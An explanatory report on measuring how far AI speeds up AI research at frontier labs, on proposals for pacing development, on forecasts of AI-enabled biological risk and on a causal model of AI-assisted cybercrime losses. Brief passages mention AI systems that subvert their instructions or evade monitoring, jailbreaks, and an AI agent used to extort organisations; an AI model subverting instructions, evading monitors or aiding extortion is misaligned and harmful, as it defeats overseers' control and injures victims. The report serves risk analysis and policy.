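| Research and development that Claude led | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
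| Staff estimates of their output | 4 times what they would produce without AI, March 2026 | Median answer in a poll of 130 research staff |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% in late 2025, 76% in May 2026 | Claude judged whether each session succeeded without corrections |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Claude compared the two choices at 129 moments |

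The code figures are the easiest to collect and probably the least informative. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Infobae, the company said in an October securities filing that Claude's share of code was over 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If code tracked productivity, engineers would have become more than five times as productive in a single quarter. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic still didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Presumably, nobody would have bothered to write much of the new code by hand.

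The 26% figure is closer to what a forecaster needs, since it covers research as well as programming. But people still supervised the work, and any such share depends on how one divides the work into pieces. Two readings are also too few to establish a trend. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027, while a standard S-curve reaches it by October 2026. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the same data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

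Half the measures in the table rely on Claude as the judge. In November, Epoch AI tested recent models and found that they preferred their own output to better work by humans. That doesn't prove Anthropic's figures are inflated, because deciding who led a project is different from deciding how good it was. But people could easily check the figures by rating a random sample of the same work.

For the comparison of next steps, Anthropic chose moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments.

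Anthropic also ran an experiment on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

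### From automated tasks to faster progress

These measurements mostly cover how much of the work AI does, which is an input. Timelines depend on an output, which is how much faster AI improves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists lines of code among its outputs. That is reasonable for judging engineers, but improving a model takes more than code.

A simple calculation shows how far apart inputs and outputs can be. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work, does it instantly, and leaves people to do the rest at their old pace. Research then moves

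1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. At 26% this is 1.35, at 50% it is 2, and at 90% it is 10. Going from nothing to a quarter barely changes the pace, whereas going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Anyone who waits for the pace to change before worrying about the share may therefore get very little warning. (The real speedup could be higher than 1.35, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or lower, because supervising it takes time.)

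Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work backwards from the eightfold rise in code. Suppose coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and they now produce M times as much code. Under a standard economic assumption about how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, they get

M^β

times as much research done. If coding took half their time, an eightfold rise gives 2.8. Kwa's other assumptions give between 2.3 and 2.9. All of this supposes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the approach. Putting the later figure of 45 into the same formula gives 6.7, which is so high that it mainly casts doubt on whether the new lines are worth as much as the old ones.

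A reader of Kwa's note described the opposite extreme, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of research, and so of useful code. An eightfold rise in code would mean that the proportions aren't fixed or that most of the extra code does little for research.

Estimates of how far limited computing power holds back these gains differ widely. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about 5, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. A more exact staff survey wouldn't settle how close overall progress is to doubling, because a true uplift of 4 would be about a tenth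 of what is needed by Anthropic's estimate and about four-fifths by Redwood's.

### Whether people can judge their own speedup

METR's trial in early 2025 is the main reason to distrust staff surveys. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

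They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast but actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported fourfold speedup would really be 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the same error applies to different people using much better tools, but it would have to reach a factor of 4 to eliminate the speedup.

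METR has since run trials with newer tools (METR, 2026). Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and either declined to take part or withheld the tasks on which it would have helped most. This reluctance makes such trials harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

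Surveys are cheaper, and METR (2026) ran one that spring, though it called the method flawed but useful. It asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, because the two can differ. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so counting four years saved would exaggerate their value. Anthropic's poll partly avoided this by asking only about projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

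METR (2026) was more critical of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the results were of little use for judging the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way they were framed. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

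*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with results graded by hand rather than by self-assessment. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

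This is compatible with a large uplift, because someone who gets a draft four-fifths of the way to the standard can still save a lot of time by finishing it. It fits less well with the idea that AI is about to lead most research, though Epoch studies AI trends and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks may differ from Anthropic's.

Measuring progress directly avoids some of these problems but does not show what caused the progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when AI wrote very little of the companies' code, so faster progress is not in itself evidence of automation. METR found that Anthropic's recent pace of progress had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so this doubling came on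 top of the earlier near-doubling.

Benchmarks also become too easy to measure further progress. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has been a popular basis for rules because it is easy to define. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and worries that international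 agreements based on monitoring large clusters of chips would miss dangerous models. A commenter replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

A fixed limit on computation becomes looser as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. AI that speeds up research on algorithms would loosen the limit even faster.

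In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss over N pieces is

−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A model's loss falls as its predictions improve, whether the improvement comes from more computing power or better algorithms. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt shared limits on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches an agreed milestone.

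Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's codebase. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the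 weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite. Auditors would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler ones.

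The third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is the hardest to measure, for the reasons above. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would also give at least as much attention to the share of development done by AI and the quality of monitoring as to model performance.

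### Proposals for slowing development

The proposals differ in what they would restrict. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party enforces it, but think other methods would work better. They mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use. Someone could steal these, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended, and progress would jump. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

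In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose restricting how companies use their computing power. Each company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. If the computing power for experiments shrank in the same proportion, the square-root relationship that Cotra uses would slow algorithmic progress to 55% of its former pace. A company could offset that slowdown by getting 3.3 times as much research labour from its AI. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

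Amodei wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (PyTorchKR, 2026) reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have also asked the US government to back an international effort to build the means of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

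Competition makes it difficult for any company to be the first to slow down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one developer would achieve little while others continued, so several would have to slow down together in a way that each could verify. Publishing the measurements can also help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures give them a clearer picture of where the company stands.

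AI companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, because they would be competitors agreeing to restrict what they produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Limits that each company adopts separately, as in Pachocki's proposal, carry less legal risk than a joint agreement, and a limit set by law wouldn't require competitors to agree.

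### Who should hold the data, and what should count as a warning

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and suggests who should collect each one. Companies would track how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Governments would confidentially receive the most sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and might publish only industry totals. Outside researchers would estimate what they could from public sources.

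METR's work at Anthropic shows why a government needs a right to the data. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic could also redact the findings, and METR depends on companies' goodwill for future access. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, which would help, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become unfavourable.

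Annual reports would be too slow. If the extra speed that AI gives engineers doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo guesses, it grows by about half in three months and more than fivefold in a year. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% quickly enough that annual reports might have included neither figure. It would be more useful for companies to collect data monthly, publish it quarterly and notify the government immediately when a measurement crosses a trigger level. Companies that already log this work could probably do so.

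Anthropic's safety policy already includes a trigger for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, this applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Because these thresholds leave so much room for interpretation, someone other than the company should decide when it has crossed one.

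The more a response costs, the stronger the evidence for it should be, as in the cost-loss rule. METR's best estimate was that progress had doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, so the chance that progress had at least doubled was perhaps 50%. That is plenty to justify inexpensive measures such as tighter security, closer monitoring of AI agents and an independent check of the figures. A coordinated slowdown costs far more, and should require different kinds of evidence to agree. One reasonable standard would be that the doubling still appears when other companies' models are included, and that a controlled test shows AI is a large part of the cause. The evidence in November did not meet this standard, because including other companies' models reduced METR's estimate to 1.4.

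A lower reading could justify a slowdown if oversight were getting worse. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that lets AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. That company would have a serious problem even if its progress had sped up by only a third. RAND's trigger, which is AI automating half of AI research, could come too late for that company.

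## Forecasts of biological risk conditional on capabilities and safeguards

Measuring how fast AI research is moving can show a government that it needs to act quickly, but not which safeguards to build. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) helps with that choice for human-caused epidemics. Participants estimated the risk of these epidemics under several sets of assumptions about AI and safeguards.

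### The scenarios and the answers

The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other biologists, but the superforecasters gave similar answers.

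Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached a given level of performance by early 2026. In one scenario, LLMs matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed experiments.

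Participants also imagined that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, and estimated how much two sets of safeguards would help. In the first, AI companies would keep their best models proprietary, so nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). In the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and screen orders.

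| Assumption | Median expert's probability of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, safeguards reduce the forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 0.85 percentage points. The abstract gives only the 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% figures, which makes the reduction look like 1.1 points.

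### A wrong date and a usable probability

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. According to METR (2026), o3 also outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. AI had probably also met the condition of another scenario by doing well on long-form questions about biological threats.

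A conditional forecast can survive a mistake like this. Write E for the epidemic, C for the capability and P(E|C) for the probability of the epidemic given the capability. A forecaster's overall probability should then be

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(E|not C).

Suppose someone with the median expert's figures thought there was a 5% chance of the capability by early 2026. Then 0.3% = 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × P(E|not C), so the risk without the capability, P(E|not C), is about 0.24%. The timing forecast affects only P(C), the probability of the capability. Once o3 had passed the test, P(C) was 1, and this person could raise their risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% without reconsidering biology or terrorism.

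The formula also shows when a forecaster's answers are inconsistent. Anyone who gave both 0.3% and 1.5% would be inconsistent if they also thought the capability was more than 20% likely, because 0.3% is a fifth of 1.5%.

However, the next group of forecasters still gave a median forecast of 0.3% for 2028, rather than 1.5%, although their survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which the institute began at least four months after the o3 result. The comparison is loose because this was a different group of forecasters.

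One plausible explanation is that participants in the first survey treated the virology test as a sign of broader AI progress. Someone who expects a capability after 2030, but is asked to assume it arrives by early 2026, may imagine that AI has also advanced faster in other ways, including at helping amateurs in laboratories. o3 passed the test without clear evidence of these other advances. A conditional forecast is probably more durable when its condition is itself a step towards the harm, such as non-experts becoming able to make influenza, than when it is a test score that people associate with that step.

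### What the safeguards are worth

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points of that, or about nine-tenths. Since every epidemic in the forecast kills more than 100,000 people, this reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average.

The average number of deaths per epidemic could be much higher. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates the risk from lone attackers using historical cases and expert judgement. It considers AI that enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and helps them plan attacks. The annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, also an increase of 0.85 points. The report estimates that this would cause an additional 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a loss of about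 $100 billion, which implies an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report reached similar medians, though with a lot of uncertainty.

If epidemics in the influenza scenario were equally deadly, the safeguards would be worth about $100 billion a year. An official who thought there was only a 10% chance that AI had this effect could still justify spending $10 billion a year on them. Checking orders would probably cost far less than that, but keeping all the best models proprietary might cost more, because researchers and businesses would lose the use of open ones.

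Ranking the safeguards requires a separate probability for each. The annual benefit of a safeguard S is

P(E|C) − P(E|C and S).

Suppose screening orders would by itself reduce the 1.25% to 0.7%, and the protections on AI models would by themselves reduce it to 0.85%. (These two figures are invented.) Screening removes more risk, 0.55 percentage points compared with 0.4. But if screening costs twice as much, the model protections remove more risk for the money.

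The ranking also depends on which safeguards are already in place. Both safeguards together bring the risk to 0.4%, so once a country has screening, the model protections remove only another 0.3 percentage points. The combined reduction is 0.85 points, less than the 0.95 points from adding their separate effects, because both would stop some of the same people.

### Less time than planned

The survey's error about the date affects when a government should act more than which safeguards it should choose. Suppose both safeguards take three years to put in place. A government that trusted the survey and wanted them ready by the end of 2030 could have waited until the end of 2027 to begin. If it had begun when the o3 result came out, they would have been ready in April 2028, 32 months earlier. At 0.85 percentage points a year, the 32-month delay would add about 2.3 percentage points to the chance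 of an epidemic, if AI helps non-experts as much as the influenza scenario assumes.

When there is no time left to prepare, how soon a safeguard takes effect can matter more than how much it eventually reduces risk. Companies can add protections against jailbreaks within months, whereas a screening requirement needs legislation in several countries. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the United States require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, including those from private companies, and then extend the requirement abroad through treaties. In the invented example, if the model protections took six months and screening took three years, the protections would remove one percentage point of risk in the two and a half years before screening began. A government should therefore start both at once, even though screening would eventually do more. The decision to keep a model proprietary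 is especially urgent because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Whether a test score means help in the laboratory

A trial in the summer of 2025 suggests there may be more time than the virology test implied. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

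Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Parry and colleagues report that the median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists expected 40% and 30%, the furthest from the result, while superforecasters came closest with 16% and 8%. The same kinds of experts had expected AI to succeed on the virology test later than it did, but they expected it to succeed in the laboratory too soon.

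The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but doesn't rule out a useful one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

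The participants' task was easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. They had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might struggle to obtain. They also worked on a harmless virus that is generally simpler to make than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. But they were complete beginners and had only eight weeks. Active Site suggests also testing more skilled people, such as PhD students. They would need less help to become dangerous, so a trial of beginners might miss the earliest increase in risk.

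AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them. One explanation is that laboratory work depends more on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

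Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong answers. These answers may have caused some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Novices' lack of practical skill might protect the public for years, but newer models can correct bad advice within months, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

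Developers are also trying to write more realistic tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, because tests built on the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Such tests may track usefulness in the laboratory better than the virology questions do, but they still measure how well AI interprets data, while a novice would also have to carry out the experiments.

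### Laboratory trials as an indicator

The trial made forecasters slightly less worried. When 65 of them answered again three months later, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 had kept it the same and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The last figure is close to the first survey's 1.25% for a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The agreement may be partly luck, because the trial's tasks are easier than making influenza, but both groups seem to think that widespread practical ability would make an epidemic about four times as likely.

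A government could use these forecasts to set a trigger for adopting a safeguard. If it decided that the safeguard was worth adopting once the annual risk reached 0.5%, the trigger would be about 15% of novices with AI completing the tasks, because that risk is halfway between the forecasts for 5% and 25% success. The median forecaster expected 7% to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so on these forecasts the trigger would not be reached this decade. But forecasters were wrong about both the virology test and the first trial, so it would be safer to repeat the trial than to rely on the forecast dates.

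A repeat trial of the same size would give only a rough estimate. If 12 of 77 people succeeded (16%), the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 25%. The results would also come late. The first trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, by which time companies had released better models. A government that needs three years to build a safeguard should therefore set its trigger well below 15%, or start the slow parts without waiting for a trial. AI companies face the same delay when they decide whether a model has reached one of their biological risk tiers.

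### How far to trust the probabilities

Nobody can check these forecasts of epidemics by waiting. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without one would barely favour the lower figure. Forecasts of tests and trials are easier to check, but someone who predicts trial results well may still be wrong about how many people would want to cause an epidemic.

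The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the second survey, before the trial results came out, a quarter of them put the risk in 2028 at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that experts and superforecasters differed by up to a hundredfold on rare biological outcomes in the 2022 tournament that also produced forecasts of extinction from AI. The range in the second survey narrowed considerably after forecasters saw the trial results and one another's answers, perhaps partly because they learned something and partly because they moved towards the group.

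With only 46 experts, the medians are also imprecise. The 95% interval for such a median runs from roughly the 17th smallest answer to the 30th, which can be wide when answers differ by factors of ten. The difference between 0.3% and 0.4% is too small to show whether the safeguards would remove all of AI's added risk.

Disagreement about the size of the risk matters less for ranking safeguards. If one forecaster starts at 0.005% and another at 1%, but both expect AI and the safeguards to change the risk in the same proportions as the median expert does, they would rank the safeguards identically. Using the $100 billion estimate, the first would value both safeguards at about $1.7 billion a year in the influenza scenario and the second at about $330 billion, so they might well agree to pay for screening.

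Forecasters who disagree about how an epidemic would come about would rank the safeguards differently. Someone who expects attackers to rely on downloaded models will care most about keeping models proprietary, while someone who mainly fears accidents in professional laboratories will see less value in either safeguard. An overall probability hides this disagreement. Forecasters would have to estimate each step toward an epidemic separately to find it, as some models of cybercrime do by feeding AI test scores into a causal network.

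## A causal model of losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published three papers on a causal model that converts AI's scores on two hacking tests into expected annual losses from particular types of cyberattack. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that this conversion is needed because a capability is a source of risk rather than a measure of it, so no one can work out from a test score alone how much harm to expect or how much of it a safeguard would prevent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine types of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

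The method comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and aircraft. They list the sequences of events that could cause an accident, estimate the probability of each event and combine the estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975, but critics attacked it and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. Even so, SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recounts that the study had traced most of the danger to seemingly minor events, and that the Three Mile Island accident began with such events in 1979. A model can therefore help people find the weak points in a system even when they have good reason to doubt its overall risk estimates.

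### From an attack to an annual loss

For each type of attack, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

AI can change several of these factors at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. AI may have made this person able to attack at all, increased the number of attacks they could attempt, and raised each attempt's chance of success.

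Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The annual loss is $50 million. AI then raises attempts per attacker to 15 a year and the success rate to 8%.

| Invented example | Attempts per attacker | Chance of success | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5% | $50 million |
| AI raises both | 15 | 8% | $120 million |
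| A defence prevents only the rise in success | 15 | 5% | $75 million |
| A defence prevents only the rise in attempts | 10 | 8% | $80 million |

Preventing only the rise in success saves $45 million a year, and preventing only the rise in attempts saves $40 million. If the two defences cost the same, a government that can afford only one should prevent the rise in success. As with the safeguards against epidemics, the benefits overlap, so adding the second defence saves only another $25 million a year.

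SaferAI also breaks the chance of success into steps. It takes them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad aims, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. Each scenario includes only the steps whose failure would stop the attack. If pᵢ is the chance of completing step i after completing the earlier ones, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

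p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The 5% in the example could come from three steps with success chances of 20%, 50% and 50%. If AI raises the second chance to 80%, the total becomes 8%. A defender can offset this increase at a different step. Reducing the first chance from 20% to 12.5% brings the total back to 5%, and may be cheaper than countering AI's help at the second step.

### Estimating what AI changes

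SaferAI first estimated every factor assuming that criminals get no real benefit from AI. It used figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals had widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario.

SaferAI then chose Cybench and BountyBench from more than 20 tests to measure AI's ability. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. An AI system's level on each test depends on the hardest task it can complete. SaferAI asked experts how likely a given kind of attacker, with the help of AI at each level, would be to complete a given step against a given target.

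SaferAI invited 43 experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, in which moderately capable criminals attack small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 best guesses along with ranges and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and revised them. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

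For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. The model answered as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

A Bayesian network connects these estimates. It is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Here the arrows run from the test scores to the attack steps and the other factors, and from those to the annual loss. To simulate a year, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of losses. The aim is to support statements such as "if AI scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

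### What the model found

The nine scenarios range from email phishing by amateurs to spying on governments and defence companies by state agencies. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, floods of traffic that knock services offline, ransomware against small and large businesses, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose proportionally most for phishing by amateurs, because AI is good at researching victims and writing personal messages to them. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests.

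No single factor of the four explained most of the change in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The simulated experts reasoned that criminals who attacked more often would risk attracting the police and run short of the infrastructure they needed. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI compares the logarithms of their increases. In the invented example, attempts rise by a factor of 1.5 and success by 1.6, so attempts account for ln 1.5 / ln 2.4, or 46%, of the increase and success for 54%.

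In the scenario that human experts estimated, AI also changed where attacks were most likely to fail. Without AI, attackers had more trouble gaining extra privileges on a computer than moving from it to others on the network. With the AI of late 2025, moving across the network was the harder of the two. SaferAI suggests using such results to decide which defences to fund. But when the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the losses. The hardest step for attackers is therefore not necessarily the best one to defend, and a defender also has to know how much it costs to halve the chance at each step.

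The two scenarios in which AI reduced losses, espionage and ransomware against large businesses, are a useful warning. The simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this can lower the average by itself. For quantities such as the loss per attack, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

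(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

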